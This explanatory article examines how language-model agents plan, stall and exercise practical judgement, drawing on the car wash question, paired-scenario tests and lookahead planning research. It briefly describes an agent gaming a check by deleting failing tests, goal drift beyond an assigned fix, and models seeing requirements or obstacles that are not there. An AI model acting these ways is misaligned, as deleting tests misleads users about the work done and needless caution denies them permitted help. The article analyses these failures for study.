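# Planning, stalling and practical judgement in language-model agents

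## What is a language-model agent, and what counts as planning, stalling and judgement?

A language-model agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again, until it stops or is stopped. The model is the same kind of program that drives a chatbot, which takes in text and produces more text. A chatbot's job ends with its answer, but an agent can run commands, open files, search the web and operate other software. A run may take seconds or many hours.

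*Building effective agents*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, separates agents from workflows. A workflow may also call a language model repeatedly, but a programmer has fixed the order of its steps. An agent chooses its own order. It also has to decide how long to think before the first step, how often to retry a step and when the job is done, and it can get any of these wrong.

### The agent loop in one small task

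Anthropic's developer documentation gives an example in which a user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". Here auth.ts is a file of program code, and the tests are short programs that check whether the code does what it should. On its first turn, the model requests the command that runs the tests, and three fail. On the second, it reads the code and the tests. On the third, it edits the code and runs the tests again, and all three pass. On the fourth, it tells the user so in one sentence and requests nothing further, which ends the run.

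The model only reads and writes text here. The harness does the rest. It is the software around the model that gives it tools, manages its memory and decides when a run ends. A tool is anything the model can request in a set format, such as a command or a file edit; the harness carries out the request and returns the output. The harness also enforces limits, such as a cap on turns. A cap of two would have ended this run before the edit, and Anthropic warns that without a cap, a request such as "improve this codebase" can run long. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, reports that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness. A test score therefore measures the model and harness together, and it is often hard to tell how much of the score is due to the model.

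A model's context is everything it can see at a given moment: its instructions, the descriptions of its tools and the history of the run. In OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, the harness adds each tool request and its output to the text so far, then sends all of it back to the model (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). The text grows with every step, and every model has a limit on how much it can take in. Near that limit, the harness replaces older material with a summary, and Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. If a user began by asking the agent to leave the login page alone, that request might no longer be in the context three hours into the job.

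The trajectory is the full record of one run, including the agent's actions, their results and any visible reasoning. A researcher who reads it afterwards has information that was unavailable to the model when it went wrong.

Many models also write out reasoning before they act or answer. This text consists of reasoning tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). After seeing the three tests fail and before editing the file, the model might write a few paragraphs about which function the tests have in common. Reasoning tokens take time and money to produce and don't change the file, so they are useful only through their effect on what the model does next.

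### Reasoning about a step, planning many, and replanning

The idea of mixing such text with actions goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). It gave the model one extra kind of action, a "thought", which stays in the context for later steps but has no effect on the outside world and returns no result. The name ReAct now refers to the design in which a model reasons before every action, which *Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2025) calls an "always-plan" strategy. In the original paper, however, thoughts and actions strictly alternated only in the question-answering tasks. In long tasks, such as a text-based household game, thoughts were sparse and the model chose where to put them.

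Writing thoughts helped PaLM-540B, a Google model of the time, only slightly on questions that draw on several Wikipedia pages. It answered 27.4% exactly with thoughts and 25.7% when acting alone. ReAct did far better in the household game, beating earlier trained systems by 34 percentage points. But *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) traced success in that game mainly to how closely the worked examples in the prompt resembled the task. The early results are therefore weak evidence that the reasoning itself improved performance, though the loop became popular anyway.

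Reasoning about the next step is narrower than planning. In the failing-test task, the agent might reason that the error mentions an expired session, so it should open the function that checks expiry. A plan covers many steps at once, such as reading the three tests, finding the function they share, correcting its date handling, rerunning the tests, and then checking the other files that call the function. Some harnesses provide a place to keep a plan. Codex, for example, has a tool for updating one.

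After the edit, two tests pass, but the third now fails with a message that the database refused the connection. The remaining steps in the plan all assumed that the fault was in auth.ts, so the agent has to replan, which means revising those steps based on what it has just seen.

*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) examines how often an agent should reconsider its plan. It compared agents that chose one tool call at a time with agents that wrote out the full sequence first and replanned only when a call failed. The agents ran on four models (GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen3-235B, GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-Flash) and answered questions from databases and Wikipedia. Accuracy was about equal, and the full plans used a half to a third as many tokens. But these were well-defined lookup tasks, where a failed call is easy to recognise. A wrong edit to auth.ts can go through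 without any error, and an agent that reconsiders only after an error message would miss it.

### Useful planning and stalling

Useful planning is deliberation that is expected to improve later actions enough to justify the time and resources it takes. Stalling is effort that changes neither the state of the task nor what the agent knows or will do next. These definitions leave out length because, as the failing-test task shows, it doesn't help tell planning from stalling.

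Take an agent that writes a full page before touching anything. In the course of it, the model works out that all three tests depend on one date function, makes a single edit and finishes. Another agent runs the tests, opens the file, runs the tests again, opens the file again, and after twenty tool calls has the same three failures and no new idea about them. The second trajectory looks far busier. It is the one that stalled. (Had the agent rerun the tests to find out whether they fail every time or only now and then, the repeat would have taught it something.)

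A controlled experiment supports the same conclusion. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed only one part of a harness, a written plan that the model maintained through the run, and tested the effect on 500 real software faults from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | Solved without plan | Solved with plan | Change in number of turns |
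|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 13.6% | 25.2% | +293% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 46.6% | 44.0% | +20% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 67.8% | 65.8% | −24% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5-128B | 69.0% | 68.6% | −23% |

The plan made the smallest model's runs almost four times as long, which helped because without it 69% of runs ended before the agent had edited any file. For the two strongest models, the plan made runs shorter and about 30% cheaper, mostly by cutting checks after the edit. For a mid-strength model, it only added turns. Only the smallest model's change in success was statistically significant. The experiment tested a written plan that the harness keeps in view, and models without one could still reason as they liked.

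Agents can stall in both their actions and their thoughts. Yao and colleagues saw PaLM-540B repeat its earlier thoughts and actions without getting out of the loop. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) defines repetition as calling the same tool with exactly the same arguments on three or more consecutive turns, and finds it in 12.4% of the samples from one unnamed model. Another unnamed model tended to get stuck in its thinking, returning to a plan that had already failed.

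A harness can easily catch exact repetition. Fan and colleagues' harness sends a reminder after five identical calls and ends the run after eight identical failing ones. Near-repetition is harder to catch. In *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents*, Cao, Sathe and colleagues (2026) studied small models trained to imitate GPT-4.1's trajectories. One of them, a version of Qwen3-1.7B, issued one slightly reworded web search after another. They scored each turn's similarity to earlier turns by shared wording, by meaning and by a stronger model's rating. Correlations between the three scores were above 0.92, and the small models repeated themselves much more than GPT-4.1 did.

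Similarity between actions is still only a proxy for stalling. Rerunning the tests after an edit looks identical to running them before it, but skipping the rerun would be careless. Cao and colleagues allow for this harmless overlap by looking at the gap between the small models and GPT-4.1 instead of the raw score. The measure can also miss stalling, since an agent can try twenty different-looking fixes and learn nothing from any of them.

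*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests instead watching a measure of progress, such as the number of tests that pass, and calling the run stagnant when that number has not improved for a set number of steps. This method detects a dry spell, which is the time since the run's best score last rose. An agent that spends an hour ruling out causes one by one has a dry spell but is not stalling. It also helps to know the headroom, which is the distance between the run's best score so far and a reference level known to be reachable on the task. If two of three tests pass, and a colleague's version of the code passes all three, the headroom is one test. When there is no headroom left, a dry spell may just mean that the work is done.

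### The decisions an agent faces

After seeing three failures, the model can keep reasoning about them or open the file. Paglieri and colleagues treat this choice between thinking and acting as a separate decision from writing the plan or carrying it out. They consider planning worthwhile only when the expected improvement outweighs the tokens it uses and the delay and instability it causes.

Later the agent must choose whether to continue or stop. Premature stopping is ending a run while further work is still worth doing, as when the agent reports back with two tests fixed and an easy third one left. Over-persistence is continuing after the agent has evidence that it cannot succeed without help, as when it keeps editing auth.ts after an error message shows that the third test needs a database password only the user has.

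An agent also has to choose between asking and assuming when a request is underspecified, meaning that it omits information needed to do the task as intended. For example, "Fix the failing tests" is underspecified if the required behaviour changed last week and the tests are out of date, because the code may be right and the tests wrong. The agent can ask, since, as Bolin points out, the message that ends a run can be a question to the user. But the user may be asleep, and an agent that asks about everything doesn't save the user any work.

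Finally, the agent can keep its objective or revise it. It has good reason to revise if, for example, the user changes the request partway through. Goal drift occurs when the agent departs from its given objective during a run without a good reason. It might start by sensibly tidying one function and end up rewriting the login system.

### Common sense and practical judgement

Common sense is everyday knowledge of what a situation requires that people leave unsaid. Systems that learn from text have difficulty with it partly because it goes unsaid. *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?* (2024) includes a definition from the researchers Liu and Singh, who note that people typically omit such knowledge when they communicate. For example, they don't mention that opening a door usually means turning the knob first. Similarly, a user who asks an agent to fix the tests doesn't add that deleting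 them wouldn't count as fixing them.

An agent can know such things and still fail to use them in time. For example, a model could answer correctly, if asked, that a refused database connection is not a fault in the code, and still spend an hour editing the code. In *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, Brachman and Levesque (2021) complain that AI research collected millions of commonsense facts but neglected how an agent decides which fact matters now, or when to give up and try something different. They count this skill as part of common sense, which they define as an ability. For the study of agents, it is more useful to give the skill a separate name, practical judgement, defined as the ability to choose what to do next, how far to go and when to seek help, where no rule settles it.

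Both kinds of failure can look the same from the outside. Suppose the run ends with the third test still failing. The model may have lacked the information that the test needs a running database, or it may have had that information and carried on regardless. The fault may also lie outside the model. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) requires finding the first failure and treating the final error as a symptom. It also rules out blaming the model for a broken environment, a wrong grader, a bad tool or a dropped instruction, even if the model recovered clumsily.

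Finding that first failure is hard. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that a wrong decision at step 7 may surface only when tests fail much later. Even frontier models have done poorly at locating the responsible step. Human labels are costly and often ambiguous, according to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), because identifying the decisive step can take expertise in the task.

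One way to narrow down why an agent failed is to change one thing and run the task again. For example, a researcher could tell the agent at the start that the third test needs a running database. If the agent now succeeds, missing knowledge becomes the more likely explanation. But the researcher has also picked out which of the many things the agent knows is relevant, and doing that unprompted is a large part of judgement.

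## Do agents see what a request takes for granted?

Long before language models existed, researchers struggled to get machines to fill in what people leave unsaid, and they first treated this as a problem of logic.

### The frame problem

In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969), John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes wanted a program to prove what its actions would lead to. In one example, a person looks up a number in the telephone book and then makes a call. They could complete the proof only by assuming that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. Nobody would think to mention this, but it doesn't follow from logic alone. A program with a hundred actions and a thousand facts might need up to 100,000 such statements, each saying that a particular action leaves a particular fact unchanged. The frame problem, in its original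 sense, is how to represent what an action changes without also listing everything that stays the same.

Philosophers later applied the name "frame problem" to the broader question of how a reasoner picks out the facts that matter. Daniel Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) illustrates it with a robot whose spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so the robot pulls the wagon out. It knows the bomb is on the wagon too, but doesn't work out that the bomb will come along. Its designers then build a robot that deduces the consequences of its actions. The bomb goes off just after this robot has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. Their last robot can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but the bomb goes off while it is still ruling out thousands of irrelevant ones.

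Dennett's version of the problem applies to language models. A model has absorbed many facts about cars, and it has to use the right one at the right moment. McCarthy and Hayes's version mostly doesn't arise, because language models don't reason from a list of logical statements.

### The car wash question

*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) describes a question that went viral in February 2026 as a clean modern example of the frame problem. The user writes "I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 meters away" and asks whether to walk or drive. The person who posted the question on Mastodon had tried it on Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and all four recommended walking. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

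Wunderlich (2026), in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, put the question to 53 models ten times each through a service of the company Opper. The models had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give their reasoning, with no other instructions. Five models were right every time: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and the older Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. Another 33 were never right, including GPT-5.2 and every Claude model tested except Opus 4.6. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten.

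For comparison, the data company Rapidata gave 10,000 people the same question and the same two options, and 71.5% of them chose to drive. Only seven of the models did better than that. (Wunderlich's post puts people ahead of 48 of the 53 models, but its own scores make it 46.)

The wrong answers mostly cited the short distance of 50 metres and the fuel saved by walking. Like the robot that knew about the bomb, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that one might need to drive the car into an automatic wash, but still chose walking. In a single preliminary run, Perplexity's Sonar chose driving, arguing that walking burns calories and producing food pollutes. In all ten later runs it made the same argument but chose walking.

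Sonar's single correct answer clearly had nothing to do with where the car was. Other correct answers may also have had irrelevant causes, and counting correct answers won't show which ones did.

### How distance and purpose affect the answer

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, tried to find out what the answer depends on. They used seven models with public weights, which let a researcher read off how probable the model makes each possible next word. The models were Qwen3 in four sizes (4B, 8B, 14B and 32B), Qwen3.5-27B, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. After a car wash question set at 100 metres, they added the word "Final:" and computed a score:

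score = log P(WALK) − log P(DRIVE)

This score is the log-odds of WALK against DRIVE. Zero means both words are equally likely. A score of +2.2 means WALK is about nine times as likely as DRIVE, and −2.4 means DRIVE is about eleven times as likely as WALK.

Six models favoured walking in all six wordings of the car wash question, with average scores from +2.2 for Qwen3.5-27B to +13.8 for Qwen3-4B. On the car wash and two similar errands, filling the tank and replacing a flat tyre, these six got 9 of 108 prompts right. The exception, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving in all six wordings of the car wash question, with an average of −2.4.

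Li and colleagues then replaced either the distance or the goal and measured the change in score. Replacing the distance moved every model towards driving. Replacing the goal, which is what makes the car necessary, generally had smaller effects, in no consistent direction. The size of the gap depends heavily on the replacement phrases, so the experiment supports a rough ranking but no particular ratio. For Qwen3.5-27B, the distance mattered about nine times as much as the goal when the new phrases reversed the meaning ("100km away", "buy a coffee"), but only 1.2 times as much when they were merely vague. For GPT-OSS-120B, the goal mattered more than the distance when the phrases were vague.

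Their next test avoids this difficulty by varying only the distance, in 14 steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They ran it on trips to the car wash and to a coffee shop. People should walk to a nearby coffee shop and drive to a distant one, so the score should fall with distance. For the car wash, distance shouldn't matter, so the score should stay flat and below zero.

No model produced that flat line. The car wash score fell with distance along much the same curve as the coffee score (correlation 0.80 to 0.97), but was lower by a fairly constant amount. At 10 metres, for example, Qwen3-32B scored +8.4 for coffee and +4.9 for the car wash. It first favoured driving at 5 kilometres for coffee and at 2 kilometres for the car wash. The purpose of the trip therefore affected the models' answers, but so did the distance, when the purpose alone should have determined them.

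GPT-OSS-120B follows the same pattern. It barely favoured walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away (+0.9), so a modest shift was enough to make it favour driving to the car wash at every distance. In Wunderlich's test, it answered correctly in one of ten runs.

This method doesn't let a model write reasoning tokens before it answers, so it measures the model's first inclination, which the model might correct if it could reason first.

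### Requirements that aren't there

Li and colleagues also tested closed models, at their default reasoning settings, on CORE-100, a set of 100 pairs of everyday scenarios they wrote. In each pair, one small edit removes the hidden requirement from the second version. For example, one pair replaces a couch with a lamp, which a person can carry. A model that has taken the requirement into account should change its answer, while one that simply favours the cautious option will give the same answer to both versions. An ordinary test that included only the couch version would mark that answer correct.

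They ran ten models, using the versions available in July 2026. The table gives four of them.

| | Chose the cautious option when it was needed | Chose it when it was not needed |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |

All ten models applied requirements that weren't there more often than they missed real ones. Claude Opus 4.6 has a perfect score in the left-hand column but ranks fourth when both columns are counted. The human figures are somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues kept only scenarios on which at least four of five raters agreed.

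The ten models still had trouble with one kind of requirement, that some object must be at the destination. They respected it 73% of the time, against 92% to 100% for other kinds, such as the requirement that a shop offer the service. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they chose driving in only 46% of runs on average. Fourteen models showed the same weakness on a looser set of 500 prompts. The car wash question tests the kind of requirement that models find hardest, so it is a poor sample of hidden requirements in general.

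### Salience bias

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, call the underlying pattern salience bias, meaning that conspicuous but irrelevant details, especially numbers, draw a model into calculation while it overlooks what the task requires. Their benchmark, SaliTrap, has 1,145 impossible requests, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. Each includes figures that invite a calculation. A model passes if it points out that the request is impossible and doesn't go on to produce a plan.

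Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest of twelve models, at 54.8%. GPT-5.5 scored 45.5%, and eight models scored below 30%. The models did worse on requests that contained more numbers.

Wu and colleagues built the set from requests that a strong model had failed, so these percentages don't show how often agents fail in ordinary use. Their main results also include no human comparison. The kinds of failure are more informative. GLM-5.1, for instance, detected the problem but carried out the request anyway on 44% of items, and passed on 27%.

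Wu and colleagues took such cases from four models and asked again about only the underlying fact, without the task. More than 90% of the answers were now right. They conclude that salience bias suppresses knowledge that the models have. That holds for these cases, but the way they were selected almost guarantees it, since the model had already mentioned the problem in its first reply. Ten of the twelve models more often carried out the request without mentioning any problem, and the follow-up didn't cover those replies. In some of them, the model may not have known the relevant fact.

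### Do better instructions help?

Jo found that a short instruction prevented most car wash errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was wrong in all 20 runs when it received only the question. It was right in 17 of 20 when Jo told it to answer in four steps borrowed from job-interview coaching (situation, task, action, result). Telling it instead that the user was at home with a Honda Civic in the driveway produced only 6 right answers. In all 17 successes, the model had described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while in the three failures it had described the task in terms of the person. The four-step instruction added no facts, but it made the model write down the goal before choosing.

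A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), shows how fragile this is. With the same ten-line prompt, the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in 100 of 100 runs. Jo then tested the four steps inside the prompt of a working product, an interview coach whose instructions had grown to more than sixty lines. There, the same model was right in none of 20 runs with one user profile and in 6 of 20 with another.

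Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which push the model to answer first and reason afterwards. One reply began "Short answer: Walk." and then went through the four steps, correctly noting that the car had to be there. The explanation is plausible, but the long prompt also told the model to play a job candidate, along with many other instructions, and the comparison can't separate their effects. The model's extended thinking was also off. Still, an agent's context usually looks more like the sixty-line prompt than the ten-line one.

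Researchers also disagree about whether such instructions improve judgement or only make a model more cautious. Wu and colleagues report that telling the model to check feasibility first raised scores substantially in both models they tried. Li and colleagues tested four models with three separate instructions: think step by step, list the necessary conditions, and break down the goal. Only one of the twelve combinations made a model reliably better at telling the two versions of a scenario apart, by about four percentage points. Telling GPT-5.4 to list conditions did not make it better at respecting real requirements, and made it apply absent requirements five percentage points more often.

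The tests probably explain the difference. Every SaliTrap request is impossible, and the answer to Jo's question is always to drive, so anything that makes a model more suspicious, or more inclined to drive, raises its score. Only paired scenarios measure false alarms, which matter because an agent that sees obstacles everywhere is not much use either.

### Is the car wash question a fair test?

IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think* recounts that critics on social media called the car wash question stupid and unclear. They have a point, since hardly anyone would ask it in earnest, and the wording may even suggest a riddle. In chorrocks's *The Carwash Test, Part II*, DeepSeek R1 worked out in April 2026 that the car had to be at the car wash, but treated the question as a riddle and answered "walk". By May, an updated version still called it a riddle but answered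 "drive". Odd wording can't explain all the failures, though. The models Li and colleagues tested failed across several phrasings and errands, and they still missed requirements in scenarios whose answers human raters found clear.

People get it wrong too, and their 28.5% error rate is higher than one might expect. That rate matters less for judging the 33 models that failed every time than for judging GPT-5, whose 70% success rate is close to the human 71.5%. Even the comparison with GPT-5 is loose, because the human rate comes from 10,000 people who each answered once, and many of them would presumably give the same answer again, while GPT-5 changes its answer from run to run, which is a problem for anyone who relies on it.

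Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, objects that the failing models are typically small or have "thinking" switched off. The chat-app tests by chorrocks partly support this. GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all gave the same wrong answer, word for word, with thinking off, and all but GPT-5.4 got it right with thinking on. But chorrocks ran each setting only once or a few times. Grok 4.3 also failed in the mode where the software sets how long the model thinks, and passed in the modes where the user sets it. Size doesn't reliably predict failure either, because one of the five models that never failed in Wunderlich's test was Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small one.

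A more serious problem is that the question is now well known. Marina Danilevsky, also of IBM, says it no longer works because it is on Reddit: "It's been learned." One model's reply, stored in June 2026 on a site run by Opper, cites the published test results as confirmation that driving is right. A correct answer from a newer model is therefore weak evidence that it would notice an unfamiliar requirement. Wrong answers are still evidence that a model missed the requirement, and 21 of the 51 new runs by chorrocks in May 2026 failed outright.

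### Broader tests and newer models

We can learn little about how an agent would handle work from a single question about a car, whatever the score. *INTUIT* (Prunty, O’Flynn and colleagues) tested everyday inference more widely, using short stories that a program generates from expert-written templates. In one, a character either puts down a glass ornament or drops it, and the reader has to predict the result. Changing that one detail shows whether the prediction depends on it. The program also varies names and objects, so a model can't have memorised the exact story.

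They compared 147 people with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and o3-mini. On stories that needed a single inference, people did better than all four models, though GPT-4o was only about three percentage points behind. The gap widened most when the inference was about what objects are for (by 10 to 25 points, depending on the model) or what people intend (by 10 to 28 points), and it narrowed when the inference was about what people feel. When a story needed two inferences, human accuracy dropped and GPT-4o matched it. The results fit the car wash question, which depends on function and intention, but these models are now old.

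The closest comparison for recent models is SimpleBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about space, time, social situations and verbal tricks. Its human baseline is 83.7%, and its site lists a model called Claude Fable at 81.9%. According to Tabbit, Claude Fable 5.1 reached 86.6% in September 2026.

The human baseline is weak because it comes from nine people who answered only some of the questions. The standard prompt on Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page also includes instructions to think step by step and pick "the most realistic answer", a considerable hint that ordinary requests don't provide. Even so, the best models now match or beat this small group on questions chosen because people found them easy and models didn't. The newest models in Li and colleagues' paired test date from July 2026, so it is unclear whether models have made the same progress on requirements they aren't prompted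 to consider.

All these tests ask for a single answer, whereas an agent also sees the results of its actions. If it walked to the car wash, it would see that the car wasn't there. ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a system learns from such results, using puzzle games without instructions in which the player has to discover the rules and the aim. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels. By November 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the test, listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Smaller models score far lower. Claude Haiku 5.5, from October, scored 2.82%.

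These games respond to every move, so a wrong guess about the aim soon shows. Ordinary work gives less feedback. If an agent deletes the failing tests, the next test report will show no failures, and the agent couldn't learn from it that the user wanted the code fixed.

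## Can current models make plans that hold up?

After understanding a request, an agent still has to find a series of actions that fulfills it. Thinking before acting only helps if it leads to a plan that works. A wrong plan can be worse than none, because the agent may follow it for an hour. If each new plan is as bad as the last, replanning just uses more time and computation.

Wang, Wu and colleagues argue in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) that language models reason well about the next step, but that planning is a different ability, which better reasoning won't supply.

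### Greedy choice and lookahead

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. A step-wise greedy policy scores every available action on how good it looks now and takes the one with the highest score:

π(s) = the action a that maximises u(s, a)

Here s is the current state of the task and u is the score, which the rule doesn't require to reflect anything that happens later. Wang and colleagues treat a language model that reasons step by step as a policy of this kind.

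Suppose an agent has two actions left to fix the three tests in auth.ts. It earns 10 points if all three pass at the end and nothing otherwise.

| First action | Score now | Points after the best second action |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-code the date that one test expects | 0.9 | 0 |
| Rewrite the date function all three tests share | 0.4 | 10 |

The hard-coded date looks better because the error message mentions that date. A greedy agent chooses it, and then no single edit can fix the other two tests.

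Wang and colleagues prove three propositions about cases like this. The first is that there is no limit to how much greedy choice can lose. If the prize were 10,000 points, the greedy agent would still hard-code the date and earn nothing.

The second is that a wider search doesn't remove the problem. Beam search keeps several partial plans instead of one, but ranks them by adding up the same scores. A beam of two would be enough here, because it would keep both actions. If another shortcut also scored 0.9, the two shortcuts would fill the beam and the rewrite would drop out. A task with enough shortcuts can fill a beam of any width.

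Third, in some tasks every greedy policy earns nothing, while a policy that looks one step ahead earns the maximum. In the example, an agent that considers one action beyond each candidate compares 0 points with 10 and chooses to rewrite the function.

These are worst-case results. The proofs take the scores as given and build a task in which those scores are misleading, so they don't show how often real tasks are like that. Limited lookahead has a worst case too. If an agent looks k actions ahead in a task of H actions, and the largest reward for one action is R, the agent can fall short of the best result by at least R × ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋. For example, an agent that looks three actions ahead in a task of 13 could fall short by at least three times the largest reward. However, greedy choice would be optimal if the scores already took the future fully into account, so the argument depends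 on whether a model's scores do.

### FLARE

The remedy Wang and colleagues propose is FLARE (Future-aware Lookahead with Reward Estimation), a search procedure that has three parts.

- **Simulating ahead.** The model proposes a few candidate actions, and FLARE plays out short sequences from them, three actions deep by default. It spends more simulations on branches that have done well or that it has hardly tried.
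- **Passing outcomes back.** A language model compares whole sequences and scores them. Every action in a sequence shares in its score, so the value of a first action depends on how the simulations that began with it turned out.
- **Committing only to the next action.** FLARE takes the most valuable first action, looks at the new state and plans again. A mistaken forecast then affects one action instead of the whole plan.

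The main experiments used knowledge graphs, networks of facts in which the agent answers a question by following links from one item to the next. Wang and colleagues ran Llama 8B, Llama 70B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o in two existing agent frameworks and changed only how the agent chose links. The accuracy figures below cover three sets of questions and are averaged over all the models and both frameworks. A "trap" is a link that scores well at first but leads to a poor result.

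| Method | CWQ | WebQSP | GrailQA | Chose a trap at the first step | Recovered after first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 59.8% | 78.2% | 76.5% | 55.6% | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 63.3% | 81.8% | 79.0% | 71.9% | 11.4% |
| Short lookahead | 66.5% | 84.7% | 81.6% | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 71.8% | 89.9% | 87.8% | 17.8% | 29.7% |

Llama 8B with FLARE beat GPT-4o with greedy choice in five of six comparisons, and the sixth was nearly a tie. The first step mattered most. Forcing a correct first action made the methods do equally well, and forcing a trap as the first action made all of them fail.

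The conditions suited FLARE, however. The agent knew where every link led, and each question came with a part of the graph guaranteed to contain a path to the answer. An agent changing a company's database usually can't try out the change first without consequences. The models were also small or old by 2026 standards.

The claim that reasoning amounts to greedy choice is an assumption, and one of the paper's own results gives a further reason to doubt it for models trained to reason. In ALFWorld, the household game on which Yao and colleagues first tested ReAct, a ReAct agent succeeded in 61.3% of tasks, and adding FLARE raised this to 77.8%. But a model trained by reinforcement learning (practice with rewards for success) to think before acting reached 77.4% without any search procedure, and Wang and colleagues themselves credit this model with partial lookahead.

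### Do reasoning models use their own lookahead?

Reasoning models often write out possible outcomes before they choose an action. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, tested whether this reasoning affects the choice. They had models play four-in-a-row on a 4 × 9 board and analysed 14 whose full reasoning they could read, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B. They used GPT-5 to turn each piece of reasoning into a tree of the moves considered.

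The models looked at most 1.8 moves ahead on average, counting both players' moves, compared with an estimated four to six for people. Models that considered more candidate moves won more often, but looking deeper made no further difference. Chen and colleagues also tried to predict each move from the tree. For every model they could fit, a rule that used only the position right after the candidate move predicted better than one that used the whole tree. Earlier research had found the reverse for people.

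They also deleted parts of three models' reasoning and had each model choose a move again. Deleting everything about the chosen move changed the choice in 32% to 60% of turns. When they put back only the paragraphs about the move itself and its immediate effect, the choice changed in less than 5% of turns. Putting back the deeper lookahead as well made almost no difference.

This is good evidence that these models write lookahead they don't use, at least in this game. Ignoring this lookahead may even be sensible. Chen and colleagues point out that if a model's forecasts of later positions are unreliable, acting on them could do more harm than good. They couldn't test the leading closed models, which show only summaries of their reasoning.

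A model might also plan ahead without writing the plan down. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for such plans in the internal activations of Qwen models. In one task, the model counted how often a digit appeared and then said whether the total was even or odd. A small network trained to read the activations could predict the answer with over 90% confidence once the model had counted the last digit, but did no better than chance before that. On some easier tasks, early activations did give a rough hint of the answer. These results suggest that the models hadn't worked out precise answers in advance, but they don't show how well the models can plan in writing.

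### Formal planning problems

A model that can't plan should fail at formal planning problems. These problems specify the starting state, the goal and what each action requires and changes, so a program can check whether a plan works. For example, a truck in Paris has to deliver a package to London but can drive only between connected cities. Early language models did badly on PlanBench, a 2023 benchmark that included stacking problems with at most five blocks.

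In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used much harder problems, some with hundreds of blocks. They wrote 360 new problems across eight domains and compared language models without tools with classical planners, which are programs built to search for plans. The results below include models added in a 2026 update.

| System | Solved, out of 360 | Solved with names replaced by random strings |
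|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

Replacing the names in a planning problem tests whether a model relies on familiar words. Gemini 3.1 Pro still identified four of the eight domains from their structure. On the other four, it solved only seven fewer problems with the names replaced, so memory of similar problems can't explain most of its success.

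Results differed widely between domains, which the totals don't show. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 problems about making sandwiches for children with allergies, where the best classical planner solved 31. It solved only 16 of 45 problems about coordinating planetary rovers, where LAMA solved 34. In Sokoban, where the player can push boxes but not pull them, it solved 15 and Scorpion Maidu solved 22.

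Long plans don't always require looking far ahead. GPT-5 produced a valid 1,729-step plan for an elevator that carries passengers to their floors, but that job largely repeats one routine. In the block problems, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal arrangement from scratch, a method that works and avoids most of the search.

These results still refute the blanket claim that language models can't plan, but they don't show that the models should do the planning. The classical planners ran on a single processor core and typically took seconds. In an invited talk at the *3rd Workshop on Planning in the Era of LLMs* (2026), part of the automated-planning conference ICAPS, Seipp said that using a language model as the planner is "still rarely the best choice" and recommended having it build parts of a planner instead.

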